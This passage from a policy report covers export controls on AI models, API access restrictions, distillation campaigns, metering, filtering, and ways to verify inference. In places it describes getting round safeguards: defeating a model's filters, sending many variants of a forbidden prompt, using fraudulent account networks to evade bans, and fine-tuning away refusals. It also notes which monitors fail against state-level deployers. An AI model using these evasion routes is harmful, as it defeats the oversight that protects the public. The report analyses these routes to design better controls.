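Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, had sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The government lifted the controls a week later, so a court has less reason to decide the question. BIS has not renounced the power. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit how far models spread (S&P Global, 2026). Kessler also confirmed that the letter had not gone through the review by other departments that licence applications receive.

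In principle, developers have a voluntary alternative. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a framework for them to show the government a new model up to 30 days before release and agree with officials on "trusted partners" for early access. OpenAI staggered its launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The order doesn't require a licence, but after the Anthropic letter a company might reasonably hesitate to refuse.

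### Bills that might reach API access

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has sent to the Senate, is the bill most likely to cover API access. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown treat the bill as a sign that BIS lacks power over remote access today. BIS no longer has a control on closed weights, so even if the bill became law, the agency would have to control the model in some other way or treat a request to the model as remote access to the chip that processes it.

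Another bill, the Cloud Security Act of June 2026, would let cloud companies report customers they suspect of misusing computing power for a foreign adversary. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (IANS, 2026) reports that the bill is aimed at rented chips, as is the licence requirement BIS introduced in November for foreign data centres. Neither measure clearly restricts someone who only sends questions to a model.

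### China's draft controls

China has distinguished more explicitly between models and their use. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The controls would cover putting a restricted model on servers abroad, but not access through APIs, websites, apps or online software, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

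According to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), a large model would be restricted if it used at least 10²⁶ operations of compute, had at least two trillion parameters, or ranked among the top ten in the world in capabilities. Like the relative threshold that Hooker recommended, the ranking moves with the frontier. It could also cover an efficiently trained model that fell below the other two thresholds. Models trained on the most sensitive category of Chinese data would be banned from export.

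The commerce ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Its answers, published in 第一财经's *商务部：对于纳入限制类的人工智能技术开展海外本地化部署 属于技术出口管理范围* (2026), and its exemption for open models produce these results:

| How a foreign customer uses a restricted Chinese model | Position under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API, website or app | Not covered |
| As a small version on the customer's own device | Not covered |
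| Through the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Covered, but eligible for automatic licences |
| On the customer's servers abroad | Covered, and likely to need an ordinary licence |
| By downloading weights that are already public | Not covered |

The restriction would apply to Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, which has more than two trillion parameters and closed weights. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max are also above the limit, but their published versions would fall under the exemption for open models. A foreign bank that can't send customer data to China would therefore find it easier to install Kimi K3 than ERNIE 5.0, although it could call either through an API.

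The consultation closed on 15 November. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies. DeepSeek and MiniMax completed registration in October for open releases and overseas licensing, according to a state-media account cited in ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Foreigners could already use DeepSeek's models, so registration did not open a new market for the company.

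The American AI Diffusion Rule would have made a similar distinction between closed weights and API access. Neither government seems to have treated a model's answers as equivalent to the model itself. That could change in China too. In July, Reuters reported that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about restricting foreigners' access to the most advanced Chinese models.

### What the American laboratories restrict

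OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publish lists of countries where customers may use their APIs, and all three have left out China. OpenAI started blocking API traffic from unsupported countries in July 2024. But Microsoft said it would continue to offer OpenAI's models to eligible Chinese customers from its data centres outside China, so access depended on which company sold the model as well as which company made it.

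Anthropic went further in September 2025 by excluding companies more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported country. Suppose three Beijing companies each own 20 per cent of a start-up in Singapore. Together they own 60 per cent, so the start-up would seem to lose access to Claude. But it has no single Chinese parent, so it might not count as a covered company under BIS's test for renting chips.

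A customer's location and ownership don't show who is using the model. Since April 2025, OpenAI has asked organisations that want to use certain advanced models through the API to verify themselves with a government identity document. One document could verify only one organisation every 90 days, which made it harder to open accounts in bulk. After the June order, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it might collect customers' nationality.

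Nationality would still be difficult to enforce as a test. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* contrasts models with physical exports, which inspectors can trace by serial number and check at the buyer's site. A model provider has the user's email address, IP address and registration form. Users can hide their location with a virtual private network, and the June order did not stop an American from forwarding answers to a foreigner.

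Vetted-access programmes instead grant access to a dangerous ability based on what the applicant needs it for. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the clearest example, in which one underlying model is offered under two names at the same price, $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and anyone in a supported country can use it. Organisations doing defensive security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through separate verification programmes. OpenAI began a comparable programme for security work, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026.

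| | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying model | The same | The same |
| Cybersecurity and biology safeguards | Strong | Eased for approved work |
| Who can use it | All customers | Organisations that Anthropic has verified |
| Main way to get dangerous help | Getting round the safeguards | Misusing or stealing an approved account |

No measure of compute could distinguish Fable from Mythos, since both had the same training and run on the same chips. The arrangement lets a biologist and a student use the same model under different conditions, which Anthropic can change without retraining it. But it fails if the safeguards fail, because anyone who fully defeats Fable's safeguards has something close to Mythos. That is why the reported flaw in June worried the government so much.

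### Distillation

A customer can also use API access for distillation, which means using a stronger model to train its own. The customer typically sends the stronger model a large number of prompts, discards the bad answers and trains its own model on the rest. It can also have the stronger model grade the weaker model's answers and use the grades for reinforcement learning. The two models don't need to have the same design.

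In January 2025, DeepSeek showed how well training a model on another model's outputs can work. It trained a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family on about 800,000 examples made with its own R1 model, and the trained model scored 72.6 per cent on a mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead applied reinforcement learning directly to a Qwen model of that size, it scored 47 per cent.

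American laboratories complain that competitors distill their models without permission. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of distillation by DeepSeek, and in February 2026 it told a House committee that the attempts were continuing. That same month, Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at copying Gemini's reasoning, and Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

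The table assumes that Claude generated 2,000 tokens per exchange:

| Company | Exchanges reported by Anthropic | Approximate tokens | Compared with the 800,000 examples in DeepSeek's experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | 0.3 billion | About a fifth |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | 7 billion | About 4 times |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | 26 billion | About 16 times |

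The three companies' answers come to about 33 billion tokens in total, far too few to have replaced ordinary pre-training, which took 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 8B. But DeepSeek's experiment suggests that a far smaller set of answers can greatly improve a pre-trained model. MiniMax and Moonshot collected enough to matter, while DeepSeek's share looks too small to explain much of its progress, unless its prompts were unusually well chosen or Anthropic missed most of them.

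Outsiders also can't tell from the number of exchanges what the companies did with the answers. They may have used some for testing rather than training. Models distilled from R1 were trained on its complete chains of reasoning, whereas American companies often show customers only a summary, which is less useful for training. DeepSeek said in 2025 that it hadn't deliberately trained R1 on OpenAI's answers, although its web data included text that OpenAI's models had written. To measure properly how much the answers helped, outsiders would need to compare a model trained on them with one trained without them, and the accused companies have little reason to publish such a comparison.

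At Fable 5.2's price for output, 33 billion tokens would cost about $1.3 million, which is hardly an obstacle. The traffic would also be too small for controls on chips to detect, since 760 H100s could produce it in about a day under the assumptions used for BIS's rental limit. Only the model provider could spot it, by connecting accounts that each look ordinary.

### Whether access should be tighter

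The risk of misuse is the best reason to restrict access to a few of a model's abilities. A model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software helps attackers as well as defenders, and a provider can't take back an answer it has sent. Verifying users' identities at least makes attackers identify themselves or steal a verified account.

Strategic rivalry is a broader reason. The United States works hard to keep advanced chips from Chinese companies, but those companies could get some of the benefit by calling American models instead. They could use the models to write software, speed up their own research or collect answers for distillation. Anthropic's rule on ownership applies to these companies even when they operate from an office in Singapore.

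However, excluding whole groups of customers reduces a provider's revenue. An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* in 2025 that the ownership rule would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Excluded customers can also switch to a Chinese model, often an open one, and the provider can then no longer see what they are doing. If the best Chinese models are only several months behind, a ban on ordinary business use gains little time.

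Cutting off foreign access to models also hurts allies. The European Commission had only recently gained access to Anthropic's latest models when the June order took effect, and it had valued them for cyberdefence as well as worrying about their risks. In The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), AI policy researcher Helen Toner called export control "very poorly suited" to the government's aim because it stopped allies from using the models to protect themselves. HSF Kramer now advises companies to plan for suddenly losing an American model they depend on. For the same reason, a foreign government could decide to pay for a weaker model that the US government cannot withdraw.

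When providers control access, they can refuse a university laboratory or approve a competitor's enemy without giving reasons, and a rejected applicant may have nowhere to appeal. But the June order was no more open. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that private letters to individual companies were replacing rules that apply equally to everyone. Days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

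The disagreement is largely about whether an excluded user can get equivalent help elsewhere. Users can usually find another source of help with everyday coding or translation, so a ban mostly moves them to another supplier. They may be unable to find an equivalent for the strongest hacking and biology abilities for some months, which is long enough to repair software or prepare other defences. This is a reason to check users' purposes for those few abilities, and to look into customers who buy very large volumes of answers, rather than sort the whole public by nationality. A published standard and a right of appeal would also make refusals easier to defend.

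### Giving out machine time or model access

Governments can widen access as well as restrict it. The National AI Research Resource pilot, which the US National Science Foundation launched in January 2024, gives researchers and teachers free use of public supercomputers and commercial clouds. For the pilot, OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for its models to support research on safety and the effects of AI on society, and Anthropic offered Claude to ten researchers working on climate change.

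Help worth $1 million could give a researcher either chip time or API access. At the $5 an hour that Heim and Egan assumed, it rents an H100 for 200,000 hours. Running at 40 per cent of its peak speed, the chip would perform about 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP in that time, enough to train the 3.8-billion-parameter model in the European Commission's example nearly four times. The same hours could instead produce about 360 billion tokens from an open model with 100 billion active parameters, run at 10 per cent of peak speed. Spent on Fable 5.2, $1 million buys at most 25 billion output tokens, with nothing left to pay for prompts.

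| | Grant of machine time | Grant of model access |
|---|---|---|
| Best model available | An open one, or one the researcher trains | The provider's best closed model |
| Can the researcher inspect or change the weights? | Yes | No |
| Can others repeat the work later? | Yes, if the researcher keeps the weights | Only while the provider keeps the model available |
| Skills needed | Running models on a cluster | Writing requests and software |
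| Who can refuse a use? | The public body and the owner of the machines | The public body and the model provider |

A historian who wants to transcribe an archive is probably better off with access to a model than with computing time. Someone studying how a model represents facts internally needs its weights, and therefore computing time to run them. Neither arrangement suits tests of dangerous abilities well, because the strongest models are closed and their safeguards may block the experiment. Free credits don't solve this unless the provider also gives the researcher vetted access.

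The American framework for trusted partners already gives officials some influence over who gets a new model first, but they use that influence for security rather than to share out scarce access. A public research programme could negotiate a fixed number of places for vetted users with each provider and let an independent panel choose who fills them. The provider would still run the model and could withdraw it, so the agreement would need to specify how long access lasts and on what grounds the provider may end it.

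## Metering, stopping and verifying use of a model API

After a provider accepts a customer, it still handles every request the customer sends. It can count the tokens, slow the account down, block an answer or close the account. It also keeps records that a regulator or court might want. All of this happens on the provider's own machines, so anyone who relies on the records needs some way to check them.

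### One request through the provider's controls

Suppose a software firm in Toronto sells an agent that looks for security flaws in its clients' websites. The agent runs on the firm's server and calls a closed model through an API.

Each call carries a secret key that links it to the firm's account. The provider knows who pays and may have checked an identity document, but it doesn't know which client or employee started the agent. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari reviews what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon offer, and describes these checks as account authentication rather than full know-your-customer checks.

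The provider also compares the account's recent use with its rate limit. In documentation Ansari saved in May 2026, Anthropic's lowest tier allowed 50 requests and 30,000 input tokens a minute, and its Tier 4 allowed 4,000 requests and up to 10 million input tokens. At those rates, an account could use 43 million input tokens a day on the lowest tier and up to 14.4 billion on Tier 4. OpenAI moved customers up its tiers as they paid more, with thresholds from $5 to $1,000. The limits therefore depend more on what a customer has paid than on what it is doing, but a provider can lower them without installing anything.

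Software then sends the request to a data centre. OpenAI can store eligible customers' data in any of ten regions, but it promises to run the model in the chosen region only if that region is the United States, Europe or the United Arab Emirates. The Toronto firm could ask OpenAI to store its prompts in Canada, but it would have no assurance that they would be processed there. Ansari adds that routing records show which region accepted a request, but not where the chip that processed it was.

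While the model runs, the provider counts several kinds of token. The customer pays for reasoning tokens but often can't read them. An answer with 500 visible tokens and 20,000 reasoning tokens takes about 40 times as much compute to generate as its visible length suggests. When an agent resends the same long instructions, the provider can reuse stored results for those cached tokens, so counting every input token at the full rate overstates the compute.

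Filters may block the prompt or the answer, and companies build them differently. Amazon sells a filter that customers configure, while Anthropic enforces its own policy on its servers. OpenAI offers a free classifier that developers can call separately, and Google lets developers adjust the thresholds for four kinds of harm. A law that required only "output filtering" would therefore produce four different kinds of filtering. When a customer uses Claude through Google's cloud, Google scans images for child sexual abuse material in addition to Anthropic's own checks.

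To scan a website, the model returns a structured request, which the firm's software can execute or reject. The provider sees the request and what the firm's software sends back, but not everything that happens on the firm's server. Anthropic and Google attach a cryptographic signature to parts of the model's reasoning so they can tell whether anyone altered it before the next call. The signature lets the provider confirm that its own records are intact, but it doesn't yet give a third party independent proof.

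Finally, the provider may log the exchange and act on it. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, and Ansari reports that Google monitors for abuse over 90 days on its standard tier and 60 days for certain advanced models. Anthropic's policy allows it to slow, suspend or terminate an account.

The compute thresholds impose no duties on inference, so a regulator would need another legal power, or a new law, to demand these records.

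| Record | What it reveals | Who could seek it |
|---|---|---|
| Account and payment details | The paying customer, but not necessarily the user | A regulator or court, which might then have to ask the customer about its users |
| Token counts | The amount of use, including hidden reasoning | The customer, who gets them with each answer, or a regulator that wants totals |
| Region | Where the provider routed the request | A customer or privacy regulator checking a promise about location |
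| Rate-limit events | Attempts to use the model faster than allowed | A regulator investigating automated abuse |
| Filter results | The suspected type of harm, with some errors | A regulator checking whether safeguards work |
| Tool calls | What the agent tried to do | The customer or an accident investigator |
| Prompts and answers | The content of the work | A court or investigator, while somebody still has them |
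| Suspensions | When the provider acted, and its stated reason | The suspended customer or a regulator hearing an appeal |

### Twenty mechanisms and the people they stop

Ansari sorts twenty mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rates them with the four labels from the earlier hardware taxonomy. "Currently deployable" now means that at least one major provider has the technology in commercial use. "Near-term" means that the technology needs two or three years of integration, and "requires R&D" means that it needs roughly five to ten years of work.

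| Rating | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Currently deployable (15) | Token counts; reasoning and cache counts; location monitoring; account identity; signed tool calls; reports of capability tests; logs of retrieved documents; visible reasoning; access control; output filters; limits on location; rate limits; permissions for agents; isolated environments for tools; suspension |
| Near-term (2) | Logs of which parts of a mixture-of-experts model a request used; attestation in secure hardware |
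| Requires R&D (2) | Zero-knowledge proofs; a hardware-backed certificate for each answer |
| Speculative (1) | Energy and cost measurements for each request |

The fifteen deployable mechanisms mostly work against ordinary users. Ansari considers three levels of capability and four roles: the developer, the company that deploys the model, the user, and someone who fine-tunes it. Thirteen of the twenty mechanisms are adequate against a user with few resources, six against a user with moderate resources, and three against a state-level user.

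None of the mechanisms is adequate against a state-level deployer, because a government that runs a model on its own machines can switch off the meter and the filter. Attestation, signed tool calls and rate limits give partial protection, and the other seventeen mechanisms are inadequate. Someone who fine-tunes the model can also train away its refusals. Fine-tuning would not remove a separate filter on the provider's servers, but someone who also controlled those servers could switch it off.

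The usefulness of each mechanism also depends on who is in charge. A national regulator could order providers to count tokens, identify accounts, filter answers or suspend customers. Countries acting together could set up a shared body to check attestations. Ansari finds that cloud platforms have the most direct controls, ten of the twenty, and can impose them on every model they host. Voluntary agreements between companies do worst and are strong only on visible reasoning.

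These ratings measure whether a technology is available, not whether a regulator can trust it. Reports of capability tests count as deployable even though no provider signs the results, and OpenAI planned to close its own testing platform on 30 November 2026. Ansari searched the documentation, including an Amazon guide of about 4,800 pages, by keyword instead of reading it all.

A second rater checked only seven of the twenty readiness ratings and agreed exactly on five. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.74 with partial credit for near misses and 0.53 without it. Nobody checked the ratings of how well mechanisms hold up against different adversaries, and at least one looks odd because it rates attestation as adequate against a deployer with moderate resources but not against a weaker one. The count of fifteen is more useful as an inventory than as a measure of safety.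 A regulator could already ask for token counts, but would have little protection against a provider that lied about them.

### Where to put a reporting line

The number used for training is far too high for one API customer. For a model with 100 billion active parameters:

10²⁶ FLOP ÷ (2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token) = 5 × 10¹⁴ tokens

5 × 10¹⁴ tokens ÷ 10⁹ tokens a day = 500,000 days, or about 1,370 years

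A customer that generates a billion tokens a day would pay $40,000 a day at Fable 5.2's output price, and would have spent $20 billion by the time it reached the threshold.

A lower threshold doesn't solve the problem, because the uses that worry governments differ so much in size. The table assumes the same model throughout.

| Use | Tokens generated | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 answers about a weapon, each 1,000 tokens long | 1 million | 2 × 10¹⁷ |
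| One agent task with 500 calls of 20,000 tokens | 10 million | 2 × 10¹⁸ |
| 800,000 answers for distillation, each 2,000 tokens long | 1.6 billion | 3.2 × 10²⁰ |
| 13 million exchanges, as in the MiniMax campaign, at 2,000 tokens each | 26 billion | 5.2 × 10²¹ |
| A billion tokens a day for a year | 365 billion | 7.3 × 10²² |

A usage threshold of a billion tokens would cover the distillation, but also any firm that ran 100 long agent tasks. To cover the questions about a weapon, the threshold would have to be so low that it also covered almost every developer who uses an API.

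For distillation, a better measure is the number of tokens a customer generates each month with the most capable models. The provider already has this figure and doesn't need to read prompts to get it. Exceeding a set threshold could lead to a check of the customer's identity and purpose, without any presumption of guilt. Regulators would have to revise the threshold regularly, since falling prices let ordinary customers buy more tokens every year.

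To detect inference scaling, a provider could instead measure how much compute goes into one task. It might look for very long reasoning or hundreds of nearly identical prompts. This requires the provider to link requests and sometimes compare their contents. An honest programmer testing many solutions to one problem would also look much like someone searching for an exploit.

Dangerous requests, such as serious attempts to get help with a biological weapon, call for a reporting trigger that doesn't depend on volume. But if a provider handled a billion requests a day and its filter wrongly flagged one in 100,000, the filter would produce 10,000 false alarms daily. As with workload classification, people would have to review the alarms before reporting any to the government.

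Ansari suggests borrowing from drug safety, where regulators run the reporting systems and look for a few severe cases among many minor ones. AI reporting could also learn from aviation, where airlines and pilots report more openly when a report doesn't automatically expose them to punishment. Investigators independent of both the airlines and the regulator also examine accidents. Without such investigators, AI providers would decide how much to disclose about their own failures.

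A regulator could also collect the total number of tokens each provider processes, by model and region, without customers' names. These totals would show where use was growing, but they couldn't be used to detect a single dangerous customer.

### Split accounts and resellers

Customers can stay below any per-account usage threshold by opening more accounts. The 24,000 fraudulent accounts in the distillation campaigns against Claude averaged 667 exchanges each. If each exchange used 2,000 tokens, the average account used 1.3 million tokens, about 1/750 of a billion-token threshold. Even at the lowest tier's limit of 50 requests a minute, an account could make 667 exchanges in about 13 minutes.

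Anthropic attributes much of this traffic to commercial proxy services, which resell access through large networks of fraudulent accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with other traffic, according to The Hacker News (2026). When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. The networks also spread requests across Anthropic's API and other companies' clouds, so no single set of billing records covered all of them.

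Okta, which sells identity-checking software, describes a large grey market of Chinese-language "relay stations" that resell API access. In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some new customers for a government identity document and a live selfie. The check makes each false account more expensive, but a reseller can recruit real people to pass it or buy accounts that already have.

Legitimate resellers cause a similar problem. The provider's token count would look the same whether the Toronto firm had one heavy client or ten thousand light ones. A rule could require large resellers to give each end user a consistent ID and to report unusually heavy users. The provider could then add up a user's requests without learning the user's name, at least within one reseller. To catch someone who used several resellers, companies would have to compare identities or payment details, which would raise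 the same privacy and competition problems as when cloud providers compare customers.

When Anthropic released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A monthly report might help a regulator understand such a campaign afterwards, but to stop one, the provider needs to link the accounts much faster.

### Checking what the provider ran

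A provider could save money by running a smaller model, using less precise numbers or cutting the model's reasoning short, and the customer might not notice from the answers. It could also bill for reasoning tokens that the model never generated, or under-report tokens to stay below a reporting threshold. Some faults are accidental. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic bug that prevented the model from choosing the most likely words and went unnoticed for weeks. It also cites tests of the open model Kimi K2 in which some companies' versions reached only 61 to 72 per cent similarity to a reference version on a measure of tool use.

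**Attestation** uses the same secure hardware that could let a cloud customer prove facts about a training run. When the machine starts, the processor calculates a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs the fingerprint with a key that traces back to the chipmaker. An auditor compares it with the fingerprint of an approved version, which could include the token counter and the filter as well as the model.

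The secure mode now slows models only slightly. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same models with the mode on and off, on a server with eight B200 chips. Well-configured inference lost about 1 to 3 per cent of its speed, though standard software lost 30 to 40 per cent in some configurations. On the older H100, *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found losses of 4 to 8 per cent, which shrank as the machine handled more work at once. Asad and Grunseid work for a company in this field, and they measured only the loss of speed, not whether an attacker could break the secure mode.

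Despite the low cost, Ansari found no major provider that offered attestation through its model API in May 2026. Google and Amazon already had the hardware in their clouds, so the obstacle was more commercial than technical. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that attestation makes everyone trust the chipmaker's keys and firmware, and that a scheme built for one family of chips doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. Attesting one machine also doesn't show whether a second, unattested machine is serving other customers.

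**Cryptographic proofs** would remove the need to trust the hardware. The provider publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the model's weights without disclosing them. Each answer then comes with a proof that the committed model can produce it from the prompt. A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing else about the weights, and checking it usually takes far less computation than running the model.

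Making the proof is the slow part. Karvonen and colleagues report that an older system, zkLLM, needed 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, plus 986 seconds to make the commitment. Newer systems are much faster. *Sable* (2026) takes 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per parameter and token on a model with 32 billion parameters, 40 to 64 times less than zkLLM. Part of the gain comes from a better chip, and Sable doesn't yet hide the weights.

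FlashProve, which does hide them, takes 0.56 trillionths of a second per active parameter and token. If that cost scaled in proportion, proving a 1,000-token answer from a model with 100 billion active parameters would take:

10¹¹ × 10³ × (0.56 × 10⁻¹²) = 56 seconds

One H100 running at half its peak speed would produce the answer in less than half a second, so the proof would take more than 100 times as much computation as the answer. That might be acceptable for a disputed answer but not for every one.

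Providers can reduce the computation needed for a proof by proving only random parts of a model's run. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, divided a run of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 into 163 pieces. Their system fixed the values at every boundary, then proved the two end pieces and three others chosen at random. The proof took 1,259 seconds to make and 46 seconds to check. If the provider had falsified one of the other 161 pieces, the system would have had a 3 in 161 chance, or 1.9 per cent, of checking it. An auditor would need to repeat the random selection independently 160 times to have a 95 per cent chance of finding the same fault.

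The model in Lim and Yong's proof also differs from the one customers use, because its arithmetic is simplified. The two versions chose the same most likely token only about 85 per cent of the time, so a proof could be valid even if the customers' model often gives different answers.

Song's system avoids this by checking samples of the provider's actual calculations. It took 450 seconds of chip time to make a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. The number of samples depends on how small a fraud the auditor wants to catch. If a fraction *f* of the computation is wrong, the chance that *k* random samples all miss it is:

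(1 − *f*)ᵏ

With *f* at one half, 105 samples reduce that chance to about 1 in 4 × 10³¹. With *f* at one tenth, the auditor needs 691 samples to reach the same probability. Song sets the probability this low because a dishonest provider could make an enormous number of attempts and submit only the proof that passed. The default guarantee covers only providers that skip at least half the computation, so it doesn't rule out one that skips slightly less. Lowering the threshold to one tenth would make the proof take about 6.6 times as much work.

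Methods that need less computation rely on less certain assumptions. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that takes 5.8 milliseconds to commit to a run of a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 388 seconds for zkLLM to prove one, but its security depends on different models producing internal values that a checker can tell apart. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports that its method adds less than 1 per cent overhead for the provider and about 0.1 per cent for the checker.

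**Recomputation** is simpler, but the checker needs the model's weights. Repeating a request rarely gives the same answer, even with random sampling switched off, because small rounding differences can change a word and everything after it. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which the same prompt produced 80 different answers in 1,000 runs.

Token-DiFR makes the comparison much tighter. The software chooses each token by adding a random number to the model's score for every candidate and picking the highest total. If the provider shares the seed for these random numbers, the checker can reproduce them. The checker then runs the prompt and the finished answer through the model in one pass and measures how far each of the provider's tokens scores below the checker's own choice. In an honest run, more than 98 per cent of the tokens match exactly.

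With 300 tokens, the test could distinguish normal models from versions with weights compressed to 4 bits. When one batch of output from each was picked at random, the test scored the altered model's batch as more suspicious over 99.9 per cent of the time. It was less reliable at detecting a small change in the randomness setting when the provider and the checker used different chips.

A related method compares the model's internal values and needs only two tokens to detect the 4-bit version. But *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) points out that matching values show only that the model could process the text. A provider could generate the answer some other way, run it through the right model afterwards and submit the resulting values.

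For a closed model, the most practical choice today seems to be having an auditor inside the company recompute a small random sample of answers. If the provider cheated on 1 per cent of answers, a sample of 300 would include at least one of those about 95 per cent of the time. The provider would have to finalise its log before it knew which answers the auditor would pick. Attestation could add protection where the hardware supports it, and cryptographic proofs could settle individual disputes once they require less computation.

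All three methods can miss requests that the provider leaves out of the log. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) proposes matching every request the provider accepts with a receipt, then recalculating the bill from the recorded use. This helps honest customers, who have a reason to produce their receipts, but a customer and a provider who both wanted to hide a request could decline to report it. Even a perfect check of the computation cannot establish who made the request or why.

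### Keeping prompts private

Recomputation needs the original prompt, and some providers have promised to delete it. Anthropic's *API and data retention* says that under zero data retention, the company doesn't store prompts or responses after answering. Banks, hospitals and law firms often want this because their prompts contain other people's confidential information. Thieves can also steal stored prompts, and courts can order providers to hand them over.

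Monitoring individual requests, which Ansari compares to surveillance of communications, is more sensitive than counting a developer's chips. It is unclear whether privacy law in many countries would allow as much monitoring as effective enforcement would need.

The argument for keeping prompts is that some misuse can't be detected from any single request. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of a user who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through. The steps of an espionage or extortion campaign may also look harmless until someone views them together. Anthropic therefore required 30 days' retention for its Mythos-class models from 9 June 2026, even for customers with zero-retention agreements. Staff can read a conversation only through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flags it, and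 a tamper-proof log records each access.

Many regulated companies found the rule hard to accept. In August OpenAI announced a system to monitor several requests together while still offering zero retention, a contrast with its rival that Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) highlighted. Anthropic announced its own alternative in September, developed with more than 100 customers, and let eligible ones use Fable 5 and 5.1 without retention until it was ready. The designs differ mainly in where the data stays and who receives an alarm:

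| Arrangement | Where the prompts stay | Who learns of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logging | With the provider or the cloud platform, usually for 30 days or more | The provider, whose reviewers may read the flagged exchange |
| Basic zero retention | Nowhere at the provider after the answer | The provider, but only from checks on each request by itself |
| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | With the customer, or with OpenAI under the customer's encryption keys | The customer gets the details; OpenAI gets the category and severity |
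| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's own cloud account, if it chooses | The customer, whose own staff review the alarm |

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* presents customer review as an advantage, since a bank's staff may already have permission to see its confidential files. This works well when a thief steals the bank's password or an employee misuses the model, but badly when the customer itself is planning the misuse, because the warning would go to the people responsible. Anthropic limits the programme to eligible customers, so protection against this kind of misuse depends largely on how carefully it chooses them.

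OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a design in which an automated alarm gives the provider enough information to suspend an account without reading the prompts. The customer can appeal by sharing evidence. This seems the better arrangement for the most serious risks, provided the alarm is accurate. If the customer refuses to share anything, neither OpenAI nor a regulator can easily check whether the alarm was false.

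Zero retention also has exceptions. OpenAI keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse, and people review them. After written notice, it can also withdraw zero retention for particular models and customers if it needs to investigate or prevent severe harm. It may then keep flagged exchanges and let staff read them.

These contracts change what a government can obtain. With ordinary logs, an investigator can ask the provider for the text within 30 days. After that, the text has probably been deleted unless somebody flagged it. When the customer holds the data, the investigator has to approach the customer, who may learn of the investigation and may have already deleted the evidence. It can also be unclear which company to ask, because when Claude is used through Amazon's or Google's cloud, the retained data stays with that cloud company.

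Token counts are easier to keep than prompts and answers. OpenAI treats billing information and usage statistics as separate from customers' content, and its promises about where it stores content don't cover billing and usage data. A provider could therefore report a customer's monthly tokens without breaking a zero-retention agreement. But it could search for hundreds of similar prompts only by running the search software where the customer stores those prompts.

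## Models run outside a commercial API

Rate limits, filters and usage logs work when a company runs a model for outside customers. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without these controls. The developer of a closed model can also use it internally before any customer has access, and then the company that would normally check how the model is used is also the user.

### How far open models trail

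On 1 December 2026 Amazon released the weights of Ergo, a model it presented as an American alternative to Chinese open models. Ergo passed 65 per cent of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, while Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85 per cent, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Ergo on two coding tests.

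Ergo cost a tenth as much to run as Opus 5.5, so a user can afford to run it more than once. If attempts were independent, a second one would raise Ergo's success rate from 65 to 88 per cent (1 − 0.35²), and the two together would cost a fifth as much as one attempt with Opus 5.5. The real figure would be lower, because a model that fails a task once is likely to fail it again. Still, for programmers who can test the results, the gap between the two models is probably narrower than 20 points when the same amount is spent on each.

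Chan estimates that the best Chinese models trail American ones by "several months or more." The best open models are Chinese, so this is a reasonable guide to how far open models lag behind closed ones, which is hard to convert from test scores into months. When a provider limits a dangerous ability to vetted customers, defenders therefore have roughly that long before people can download a model with a similar ability.

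The largest open models are also hard to run. In late October the French company Mistral published the weights of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model (The Next Web, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026). Anyone can download the weights, but few people own a machine with enough memory to hold them.

### Serving a trillion-parameter model

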